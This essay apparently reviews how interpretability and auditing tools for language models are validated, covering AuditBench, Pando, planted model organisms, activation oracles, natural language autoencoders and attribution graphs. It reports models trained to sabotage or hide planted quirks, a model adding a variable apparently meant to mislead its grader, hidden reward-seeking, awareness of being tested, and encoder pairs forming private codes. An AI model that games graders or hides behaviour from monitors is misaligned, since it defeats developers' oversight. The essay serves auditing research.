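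This comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools. SAEs, oracles and the logit lens reported activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools used many prompts that the agent could influence with a hint. AuditBench therefore shows which finished tools worked best for this agent, but not how much an auditor could learn from a model's internals under the best conditions.

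The success rate also ignores false alarms, because nine wrong guesses do not lower it and every model has a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 50% would also clear both harmless models one time in four. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide their behaviour.

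### Choosing the baseline

One of the AuditBench models is sceptical of AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. After training on documents and SFT, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. The uplift is

8/16 − 1/16 = 7/16, or about +44 points.

But scaffolded prefilling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. With that as the baseline, the result becomes

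8/16 − 15/16 = −7/16, or about −44 points.

Both calculations are correct. The SAE is worth using for someone who would otherwise only chat with the model, but it should not replace scaffolded prefilling for someone who already has it. Adding the SAE to prefilling might still be worthwhile, but testing that would require runs with both. A weak baseline can easily make an interpretability tool look good, so the fairest baseline is usually the best method that doesn't need the model's internals, given the same amount of time and number of prompts.

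### Having the evidence and missing the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often leave useful tools alone. When they had text completion without scaffolding, they never used it in two thirds of the runs.

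Tools can also distract the agent. Models that the researchers steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions. With Petri, the agent relied heavily on the summaries and asked the model far fewer questions of its own. This helped it find one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found another, an unusually strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

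Finally, coming up with the right hypothesis is much harder than recognising it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. An SAE showed features related to the inputs and outputs of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In a test without the agent, the judge knows the answer and can see at once why such features matter. Such tests are useful for improving a tool quickly, but they probably overstate how much it will help an auditor who doesn't know the answer. A better agent might close some of the gap, so a poor result in AuditBench doesn't mean the tool's output contained nothing useful.

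### Pando

If a model will describe its hidden rule when prompted in the right way, a tool may also seem to help only because the baseline didn't include such a prompt. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training models to explain their rule correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B into 720 models that answer yes or no according to random decision trees. Each input has ten labelled fields, and each tree uses one to four of them. For example, a model might recommend a car only if it is red and has more than 200 horsepower. The models with false explanations name fields that their tree doesn't use.

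An agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers, and sometimes one tool's output for the same inputs. It writes a rule, and another language model uses the rule to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs. The table shows how often these predictions were correct.

| What the agent sees | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
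| Answers and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Answers and RelP scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Answers and plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Answers and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Answers and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Answers and a traced circuit | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP, the relevance method used earlier to find circuits, here scores how much each field mattered to the answer. Its largest gain over the ten answers alone is 6.4 points, when the model explains itself truthfully, but in that case simply asking the model does 2.4 points better than RelP. When the model's explanations are false, RelP beats asking by 5.6 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing make little difference or do slightly worse than the answers alone.

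Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on uplift. Let D be the answers that an auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For an auditor who makes perfect use of all the information,

0 ≤ accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I measures how much W reveals about Y that the auditor couldn't already learn from D, V and X. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. Under this limit, a tool must supply at least 0.005 nats of information to raise accuracy by five percentage points, since √(0.005 / 2) = 0.05. A perfect auditor would ignore useless output, so its uplift could never be negative, but some tools made AuditBench's imperfect agent perform worse.

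Gradient methods probably helped because they track how a model uses a field. In 80 of the car models, whether a field belonged to the rule explained a further 56% of the variance in RelP scores, after accounting for the field's name and value. For logit lens scores, it explained about 2%, while the field's name explained 47%, so the logit lens tends to give "colour" a similar score whether or not colour is part of the model's rule.

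The gains were still modest. RelP was much better at identifying the right fields than at helping the agent find the exact thresholds, and with four fields every method scored between about 57% and 61%. On models without true explanations, RelP led by about 10 points when the agent had only three answers, but the gap narrowed as it got more. A coding agent spent more than 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the method and gained only one or two points over RelP.

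A tougher baseline is a simple program that searches for decision trees that fit the ten answers and lets them vote, without using a language model or any internals. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, close to RelP in the first and almost equal to it in the last. The program had an advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, but some of RelP's uplift may still reflect how poorly the language model reasoned from the ten answers.

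Pando's design also suits gradient methods, because every rule depends on labelled fields in the input. Secret loyalty to a government doesn't appear as a field in the prompt, so scoring each field would be less useful for finding it.

### Traces of the training

AuditBench and Pando both rely on narrow fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on many examples of one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can make planted behaviour unusually easy to find. Their method has three steps:

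1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences.
3. Add a scaled-up difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers an unrelated prompt.

The answers then resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about cakes produced something like a baking manual when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An agent with this information identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, although it could ask ten times as many questions.

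Minder and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by leaning towards cakes whatever the prompt. When the researchers removed this bias, models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of three got better at predicting ordinary text. The broader fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A tool that scores well on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be detecting this bias, which might be absent when a behaviour comes from ordinary training.

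### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training recipe matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven recipes and adjusted them so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, one recipe's quirk might be easier to find simply because it was stronger.

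Success still varied widely. Activation oracles found the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time across all the directly trained models, but an average of only 10.8% of the time with one recipe. That recipe put the quirk into the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of the model's original training in which it learns to prefer one answer to another. This is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident.

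Szablewski and colleagues also trained "student" models on answers from "teacher" models that already had a quirk, always using a different base model for the student. The oracles found the quirk in 16.3% of cases, and in only 5.6% when the teacher had learned it through DPO. One possible reason is that the students learned from fairly normal answers, whereas the teachers had learned from odd, artificial texts.

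The ranking of recipes from easy to hard changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in a test with the cake models, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the pattern. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models from many recipes while holding the strength of the behaviour constant.

The two studies disagree about how well a popular remedy, mixing in unrelated examples, works. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of both, and the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four. Mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in some of Minder and colleagues' models, which may account for part of the difference.

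### Is the model organism healthy?

A fine-tuned model can have the right quirk and be damaged in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compare two cake models that showed their quirk equally often, about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. They propose three requirements:

- **The behaviour is there.** The model shows it when the trigger is present and not when the trigger is missing.
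- **Other abilities survive.** The model keeps its general knowledge and can still hold a conversation.
- **The output looks natural.** Neither the model's written reasoning nor its activations give away the fine-tuning on unrelated prompts.

They applied these requirements to 80 of Pando's models that had learned no explanations. On a standard conversation test, the models scored 86% as well as the original Gemma. Their written reasoning scored only 47% for naturalness, where 100% means a judge can't tell it from Gemma's. Retraining the models with DPO repaired much of the damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando may therefore be due to damaged models, though this correlation doesn't show that it would beat the baseline on undamaged ones.

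More capable models can be easier or harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. Among models with a racial bias, the activations of those with more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, but among models with a gender bias, the activations of those that were better at conversation revealed less.

Their practical advice is to train with DPO, avoid mixing in chat data without a good reason, and move the weights part of the way back to the original model:

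new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

In one example, q = 0.8 kept the bias about as strong as q = 1 and restored some of the lost abilities. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak. The advice on chat data contradicts that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. The medical models had almost no activation traces to remove, and the chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

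These requirements help reject broken models, but they measure closeness to the original model, which isn't quite the same as realism. A model that develops an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training may also change in many other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that their measures are only proxies for realism and that researchers could optimise for them too heavily.

### From planted behaviour to the real thing

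A tool that finds planted behaviour can detect at least that kind of behaviour when someone plants it that way. The result is stronger evidence that the tool can find behaviour from ordinary training if it also works on student models, on quirks from the original preference training, and without access to an earlier version of the model. Szablewski and colleagues found that most of their best results required comparison with an earlier version, which an auditor may not have.

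Failure to find planted behaviour is also informative. Zhong and colleagues argue, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench, that a tool that fails an easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one. This may not hold if the test model is artificial or damaged in a way that hurts the tool, or if the auditor misuses the tool's output. Planted behaviour can also be harder to find in some ways. AuditBench's models were specially trained not to reveal theirs, while a model that picked up a bad behaviour by accident might describe it when asked.

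In a real audit, as with hypotheses from SAEs, auditors can check a suspicion with new prompts. How much it means to find nothing depends on how often the audit would have missed the behaviour. Suppose that one model in ten has a certain hidden behaviour and that the audit never raises false alarms. On AuditBench models trained with documents and SFT, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time. At that rate, the chance that a model has the behaviour after an audit finds nothing is

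(0.1 × 0.134) / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9) = 1.5%.

On models trained with conversations and KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, the chance would fall only from 10% to 8%. Nobody knows which of these models, if either, is more like one that developed the behaviour in ordinary training.

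## Deployed models, where there is no answer key

Researchers who study a deployed model have neither a known mechanism nor a red team to confirm their answer, so they must rely on indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction made before the test | Researchers can't adjust the explanation to fit the result | A wrong explanation may predict the same result |
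| Agreement between methods that fail in different ways | Unrelated errors rarely produce the same answer | The methods may share an error, for example because they learned from the same text |
| An intervention with the expected effect | The model responds to what the explanation names | The intervention may create the effect |
| Success against a simpler method | The tool adds something | The simpler method may have had too few attempts |

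The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we can trust microscopes because different instruments agree. Such agreement is still fairly rare in research on language models, where most findings rest on interventions.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the steps by which a model arrives at one word on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the current version at Anthropic. They build each graph from a replacement model, in five steps:

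1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs using features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, but keep attention fixed at the saved values.
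3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP, add the difference back as an error term.
4. Draw an arrow from each feature to the later ones it affects. The strength of the arrow is the feature's activity times the weight that connects the two.
5. Remove the least influential features. The default setting keeps about a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

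After step 3, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error terms force it to, so measures taken without them are more informative. For a small 18-layer model, the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy words didn't inflate the score. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released to the public. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest started at error terms, which nobody can interpret.

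Even an accurate replacement model may use a different mechanism from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Disturbing the first path should therefore change the last digit but leave the size roughly right. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The separate paths seem to be real, but the graph did not show exactly what happens when one of them fails.

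These checks are also coarse, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers usually changed several features at once, looked at the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. They kept attention fixed during the tests, so they could not see whether a change would have redirected it. In a broader test, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching the first one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers.

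The graphs are uninformative whenever the interesting step is choosing where to attend, because the method takes attention as given. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this problem made the graphs "essentially useless". In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term. Ameisen and colleagues chose their case studies from prompts where attention mattered less, so the paper's successes don't indicate how often a graph would help on a new prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released the software, so others can now test this on open models.

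### Readers that answer in plain language

Attribution graphs take a long time to read. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead produce sentences.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers train an oracle by inserting activations from the target model at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and adding a question whose answer they know. For example, the oracle might have to give the words just before or after the activation, or answer a question about the instructions at the start of the target's prompt. The researchers then test it on questions about information that the target's input text does not contain.

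Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions and answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in words. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both are first trained on another model's summaries of the text, which gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training rewards the verbalizer when its descriptions lead to more accurate reconstructions, and raises explained variance to 0.6 to 0.8.

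But a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a closely related method. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev concluded that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

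The two copies can develop a private code. In artificial tests with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently came to rely on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information isn't hidden in the exact choice of words. But this test can't rule out a code made of false statements, because a mention of a king that has come to stand for something else would still do so in French.

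Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) often made false claims about the input text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as other scores improved. Given a text on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training doesn't reliably fix the problem, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that it can eventually lower some auditing scores.

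### Separating a reading from a guess

Suppose a target model processes the words "United States", and a reader model that receives its activations answers "dollar" when asked for the country's currency. The target may have already retrieved the currency, and the reader found it in the activations. But the reader may have recovered only the words "United States", which researchers call *text inversion*, and supplied the currency from its own training. In that case, someone who has the prompt would learn nothing new about the target from the answer.

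Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this possibility on such questions in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They compared two earlier kinds of reader with an ordinary language model that was given the text and the question but no activations.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained to answer questions about activations (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
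| Untrained reader (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither reader did better than answering from the text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had a language model answer from the reconstruction alone. On most tasks this did about as well as the trained reader. Finally, they tested readers that contained information the target lacked. These readers used that information to make up answers, which is the clearest sign of guessing because the answers could not have come from the target.

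Asking for something that isn't in the text is a better test of a reader. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. NLAs that had not been trained on the fine-tuned models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They can't have copied the word from the text, but they could have guessed it from the hints. To rule this out, researchers would have to give a model the same hints, without the activations, and count how often it guesses the word.

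Other controls only require repeating the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed, since oracles may favour whichever comes last. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, sampled twenty answers to each question. For free-text answers, agreement among the twenty was the best predictor of whether the oracle was right. However, they tested this only on secret words, and an oracle that relies on its own knowledge could give the same wrong answer twenty times.

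Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training of activation oracles in four ways in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The changes made the oracles noticeably more pleasant to use, but the team found only marginal gains in capability.

### Would this change your answer?

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict when the behaviour will change. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations this way, using behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a user showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a function called randomNum with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in one of 30 responses.

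An automated pipeline finds such cases in four steps:

1. Run the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have other instances of the model judge whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

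The right answer is a set of claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, rather than the explanation itself. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was no more than 15. The researchers left out edits with results in between. False claims are also plausible, because they come from hypotheses the agent thought worth testing.

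Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either target model, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. On Gemma's 1,294 claims, the researchers varied the number of calls and the number of positions each call covered. Across these settings, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools also didn't help models from two other companies, nor did they help when another Claude model spent a night optimising the instructions.

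The tools influenced the predictions, but misleading output cancelled out the useful hints. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. An auditor looking for a planted secret can watch for a concept unrelated to the conversation, as with traces of narrow fine-tuning. This doesn't work for Gemma's mistake, because "max" and "min" are in the prompt, along with many other things that might have mattered.

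Several of the study's researchers had helped create activation oracles and NLAs, so they had little reason to want a negative result. The result applies only to tools that read activations. The researchers excluded steering and patching because intervening on a model comes close to running the experiment whose outcome is to be predicted. They also selected behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can explain. Tools might be more useful for behaviours whose causes no edit can isolate, but nobody could check their answers this way.

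Karvonen and colleagues also question whether researchers much need such tools for suggesting hypotheses, which was the role that remained for SAEs. They took the four case studies in the NLA paper where a tool had suggested a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of samples. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. But a researcher who can get the right hypothesis within three guesses mainly needs help choosing between the guesses.

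A second experiment trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The models improved substantially, but a different model trained on the same data did equally well. There was therefore no sign of the privileged access that some researchers hope will make models good at explaining themselves.

### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much more ambitious claim about its deployed models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude keeps a small set of internal representations that it can report on, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them. They compare this to the global workspace theory of the human brain, in which information becomes consciously accessible when many specialised processes can read it. They take no position on whether Claude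 has subjective experience.

The *Jacobian lens* finds these representations. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activation would affect the model's present and future outputs, then averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to use that token when the occasion arises. The *J-space* contains the activations that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

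To test the lens, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers defined the directions by their effect on the output. So they also derived a direction for each concept independently, from the model's activations when someone asks about the concept, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. At equal strength, swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers,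 the outside part's success rate fell to zero. This is good evidence that most of a concept's representation has little to do with reporting it. But some circularity remains, because the researchers still used the lens to define which part was inside.

Tests of other functions are more persuasive because the definition of the lens does not guarantee their results. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target words hardly ever appeared. According to Anthropic, a model that could not use its J-space still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. However, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output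 is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report exchanging several rounds of questions with Anthropic while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to those questions. This is closer to a demanding peer review than to a replication. Lens readings are now available for some open models, so independent groups can at least test whether the findings hold in those models.

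### Internal evidence in a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview relied on internal evidence for two related claims.

In a case described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model in training had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, suggesting that the model had thought about how it would be graded without saying so.

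The other claim concerned tests of whether the model would cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model behaved so well in these tests that Anthropic became suspicious and used a linear probe to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The model did so between 8% and 17% of the time.

The strongest published support for the first claim comes from a different model. In an artificial task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the NLA descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of adding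 a random direction. This shows that NLAs can pick up a hidden consideration that affects the answer, but not that they did so for Mythos Preview, where the name of the variable alone would make most readers suspect an attempt to fool a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether NLAs can detect when Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each conversation and flagged the conversation if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of them. An error rate of just 1% per description would flag 39% of ordinary conversations if the errors were independent. The grading model flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. Making the test scenarios more realistic also lowered the share of conversations flagged, as the researchers had predicted. These are good results, given that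 nobody can observe the belief directly, but a tool that merely responded to artificial-sounding text would produce much the same pattern.

During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Both the NLA and an attribution graph indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The NLA descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the wrongly reported result and not before, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the early calculation, but the conclusion about deception depends on how the researchers interpreted the NLA descriptions.

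Anthropic's researchers did all of this corroboration. Outsiders would need access to the company's models and training transcripts to repeat it. Without that access, they can test only the method, using the NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Gemma and found no benefit, but they also work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Li and colleagues' critical results are independent but concern older readers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the system cards for two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, hedge most of their examples of this kind.

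## Comparisons with microscopes and brain scanners

Supporters of interpretability often compare their methods with older instruments, mostly the microscope and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to explain why readings from inside a deployed model might deserve trust. People came to trust microscopes even though nobody could check the first drawings of cells against a known answer.

### Cells and check-ups

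Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that the microscope gave biologists a new object to study, the cell, rather than just a more detailed view of familiar things, and that a new field grew up around it. They wondered whether studying single neurons and weights could do something similar, on a smaller scale, for neural networks. OpenAI named its public collection of pictures of neurons from nine vision models Microscope, and hoped researchers would study the models as biologists study a few chosen species.

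The essay acknowledged that researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Olah and colleagues took some comfort from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. In the same spirit, Olah and colleagues offered three speculative claims about neural networks: networks consist of understandable features, these features connect into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

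Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more ambitious comparison in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He describes a "brain scan" for new models that would probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, first to diagnose a disease and then to check whether the prescribed drug is working. He calls this a long-run aspiration but expects researchers to achieve it within five to ten years.

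The microscope comparison treats interpretability methods as tools for discovery, while the MRI comparison treats them as tools for diagnosis, which requires much more validation. A microscope can reveal a new organism even if it misses most of what is in a drop of water, but a doctor who wants to rule out a disease needs to know how often the scan misses it.

### Two kinds of MRI

An MRI scanner places the body in a magnetic field at least 30,000 times as strong as the Earth's, according to Métraux and Frisch (2020) in *Some critical remarks on the epistemology of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI)*. The scanner then disturbs the protons in the body, which give off radio signals that differ between tissues. Structural MRI uses these differences to show anatomy, such as the outline of a tumour. A surgeon who operates can see whether the tumour is there.

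Functional MRI (fMRI) is meant to show which parts of the brain are active, but it measures the activity of neurons only indirectly. Active regions receive more oxygen-rich blood within a few seconds, which slightly changes the MRI signal. Researchers scan the brain repeatedly while someone does a task, then test whether the signal in each small block of tissue, called a voxel, rises and falls with the task. The coloured patches in published images are the voxels that pass this test.

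Amodei's doctor could diagnose many diseases with structural MRI, but a tendency to deceive is much more like what people hope to learn from fMRI. Developers already have the equivalent of a perfect structural scan, since they can read every weight in a model. They lack a reliable way to work out from those numbers what the model is doing, and fMRI has a mixed record on the corresponding problem in brains.

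Métraux and Frisch object to the idea that fMRI is a window into the brain. They argue that a thermometer measures a temperature that exists without it, while a scanner creates the proton states it measures. This alone doesn't make the results wrong, since a radar station also creates the echo it detects, and the echo still shows where the aircraft is. But the distinction is useful for sparse autoencoders. A network's activations exist whether or not anyone records them, while a latent exists only because somebody trained a dictionary with particular settings on particular text.

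### Why biologists believe their microscopes

In *Microscopes*, Hacking (1983) asks why biologists believe in structures that they can see only through an instrument, and gives an answer that has little to do with optics.

One reason is that biologists can act on what they see. They push a fine glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw, and watch fluid enter the part of the cell they aimed for.

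Agreement between instruments based on different physics is another reason to trust what they show. Electron microscopes showed small dots in blood platelets, which researchers called dense bodies, but these might have been artefacts of the instrument. Researchers mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope, then prepared some of them for a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the specimen gives off. The same dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same squares. The two processes have almost nothing in common, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the pictures.

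A third reason is that the grid's makers know what a correct image of it should look like. They draw the grid at a large size, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Researchers who compile a program into a network's weights use the same reasoning.

Hacking thinks agreement can justify concluding that the dense bodies exist without knowing what they are. Finding that out would take biochemistry. In 1947, *Life* magazine presented an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene, but according to the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, biologists then understood so little about genes that the caption made no sense. Agreement isn't conclusive either. If dark patches on a hot road stay in the same place from several angles, it is reasonable to conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, but this will sometimes be wrong.

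### Are interpretability methods independent?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching all work on the same activations. This needn't be a problem, since Skaer's two microscopes also examined the same platelets, but the methods should make unrelated errors. In microscopy, many errors can arise between the specimen and the image, and they differ between electron and light microscopes. A computer copies activations exactly, so a second method has hardly any errors to catch at this stage, and most errors come from later steps.

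| Method | What can mislead it |
|---|---|
| Probe | The choice of labelled inputs, and the assumption that the property has a simple form, such as a direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | The training text, the assumption that a few directions add up to each activation, and the labels people or models give to latents |
| Activation patching | The choice of prompts and of replacement values |
| Reading the weights | Wrong labels for the neurons that the weights connect, and small weights that the researchers ignore |

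Methods often share these weaknesses. Suppose poorly chosen prompts mislead both a probe and a patching experiment in 8% of studies, and each method also fails independently in 2% of the remaining studies. Each method is then wrong in about 9.8% of studies. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 1% of studies, and a second method would help a lot. But because they share prompts, both are wrong in about 8%, so the second method adds very little.

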